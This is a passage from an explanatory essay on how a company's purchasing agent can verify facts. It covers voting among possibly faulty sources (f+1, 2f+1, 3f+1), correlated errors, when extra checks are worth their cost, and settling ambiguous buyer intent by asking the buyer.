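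Chandra acknowledges that a registry could give one company the same false answer at every location while giving other companies the correct one. Detecting this requires a public append-only log of the registry's answers that the companies can compare. Chandra also acknowledges that a checker can't detect a missing agent if it never asks about that agent, and that registries that copy their data from one feed will all repeat its errors.

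### Outvoting faulty sources

If at most *f* sources are faulty, *f* + 1 sources are enough to reveal a problem, because at least one of them is sound and will contradict a false answer. Outvoting the faulty sources takes

2*f* + 1

sources. The *f* + 1 sound ones then always outnumber the faulty ones. With one faulty source, that means two to reveal the problem and three to outvote it, as with the sensors on the Boeing 737 MAX.

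The formula assumes that all the sound sources answer, that they give the same answer and that nobody can alter the replies. If *u* sound sources may also be unreachable, the company needs 2*f* + *u* + 1 sources, or four when one is faulty and one is unreachable. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that at least 3*f* + 1 sources are needed if they have to agree among themselves by exchanging unsigned messages.

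The company also has to get *f* right, which is difficult when faults have a common cause. If three sources are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in about 0.03% of cases. If a tenth of each source's errors affect all three, the figure rises to about 0.12%. Three registries that share one data feed should count as a single source.

Voting among sources is suited to checking copies of a fact that has a settled origin, but it can't replace the party whose decision creates the fact. If two colleagues say the buyer approved the order and the buyer says otherwise, the buyer's answer should decide it, since only the buyer can give that approval.

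### Who checks the source

No chain of checks can provide certainty, because the outside source used to check an agent may also be wrong, and so may anything used to check that source. Every design has to trust something without a further check, such as a security chip or a clerk's reading of a delivery note.

An imperfect extra check is still useful if it catches some errors that the agent would miss, at a reasonable cost. Suppose the supplier's ledger wrongly shows one order in 2,000 as accepted. For a $4,180 order, even a perfect extra check would save at most about $2 on average, so a $10 phone call wouldn't be worth it. For a $4 million order, the same call would save up to $2,000 on average. A company can stop adding checks when the next one would cost more than the errors it is likely to catch.

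Sources can also check one another, which avoids an endless chain of checks. The supplier issues an invoice from its ledger, the warehouse counts the delivery, and the bank records the payment. The supplier wants its money and the buyer wants the filters, so each has a reason to look for mistakes that favour the other. Chandra similarly suggests comparing the records of several independent checkers in case one is dishonest.

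The sequence can end at the party whose decision makes the fact true. If the fact is whether a buyer approves, someone may still have to verify that a message came from the buyer, but after that there is no further record to check. The buyer can make a bad decision, but that is a different problem from misreporting one.

### Facts with no authoritative source

Some beliefs have no outside source that can settle them. If the buyer writes "order the usual filters" and the last two orders were for different models, the purchase history is only evidence of which model the buyer meant, and no other record settles it. The buyer is the best person to ask, but may have forgotten, may never have had a particular model in mind, or may want something else by the time the agent asks. Similarly, an agent can't check whether a report is "good enough" or a supplier is "reliable" until somebody chooses a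 standard.

The agent can't verify what the buyer meant, but it can often show both models with their prices and delivery dates and ask the buyer to choose. The choice creates a new approval for one exact order, which the company can record and check. If the buyer clicks without reading, however, the agent may order the wrong filters with a valid approval.
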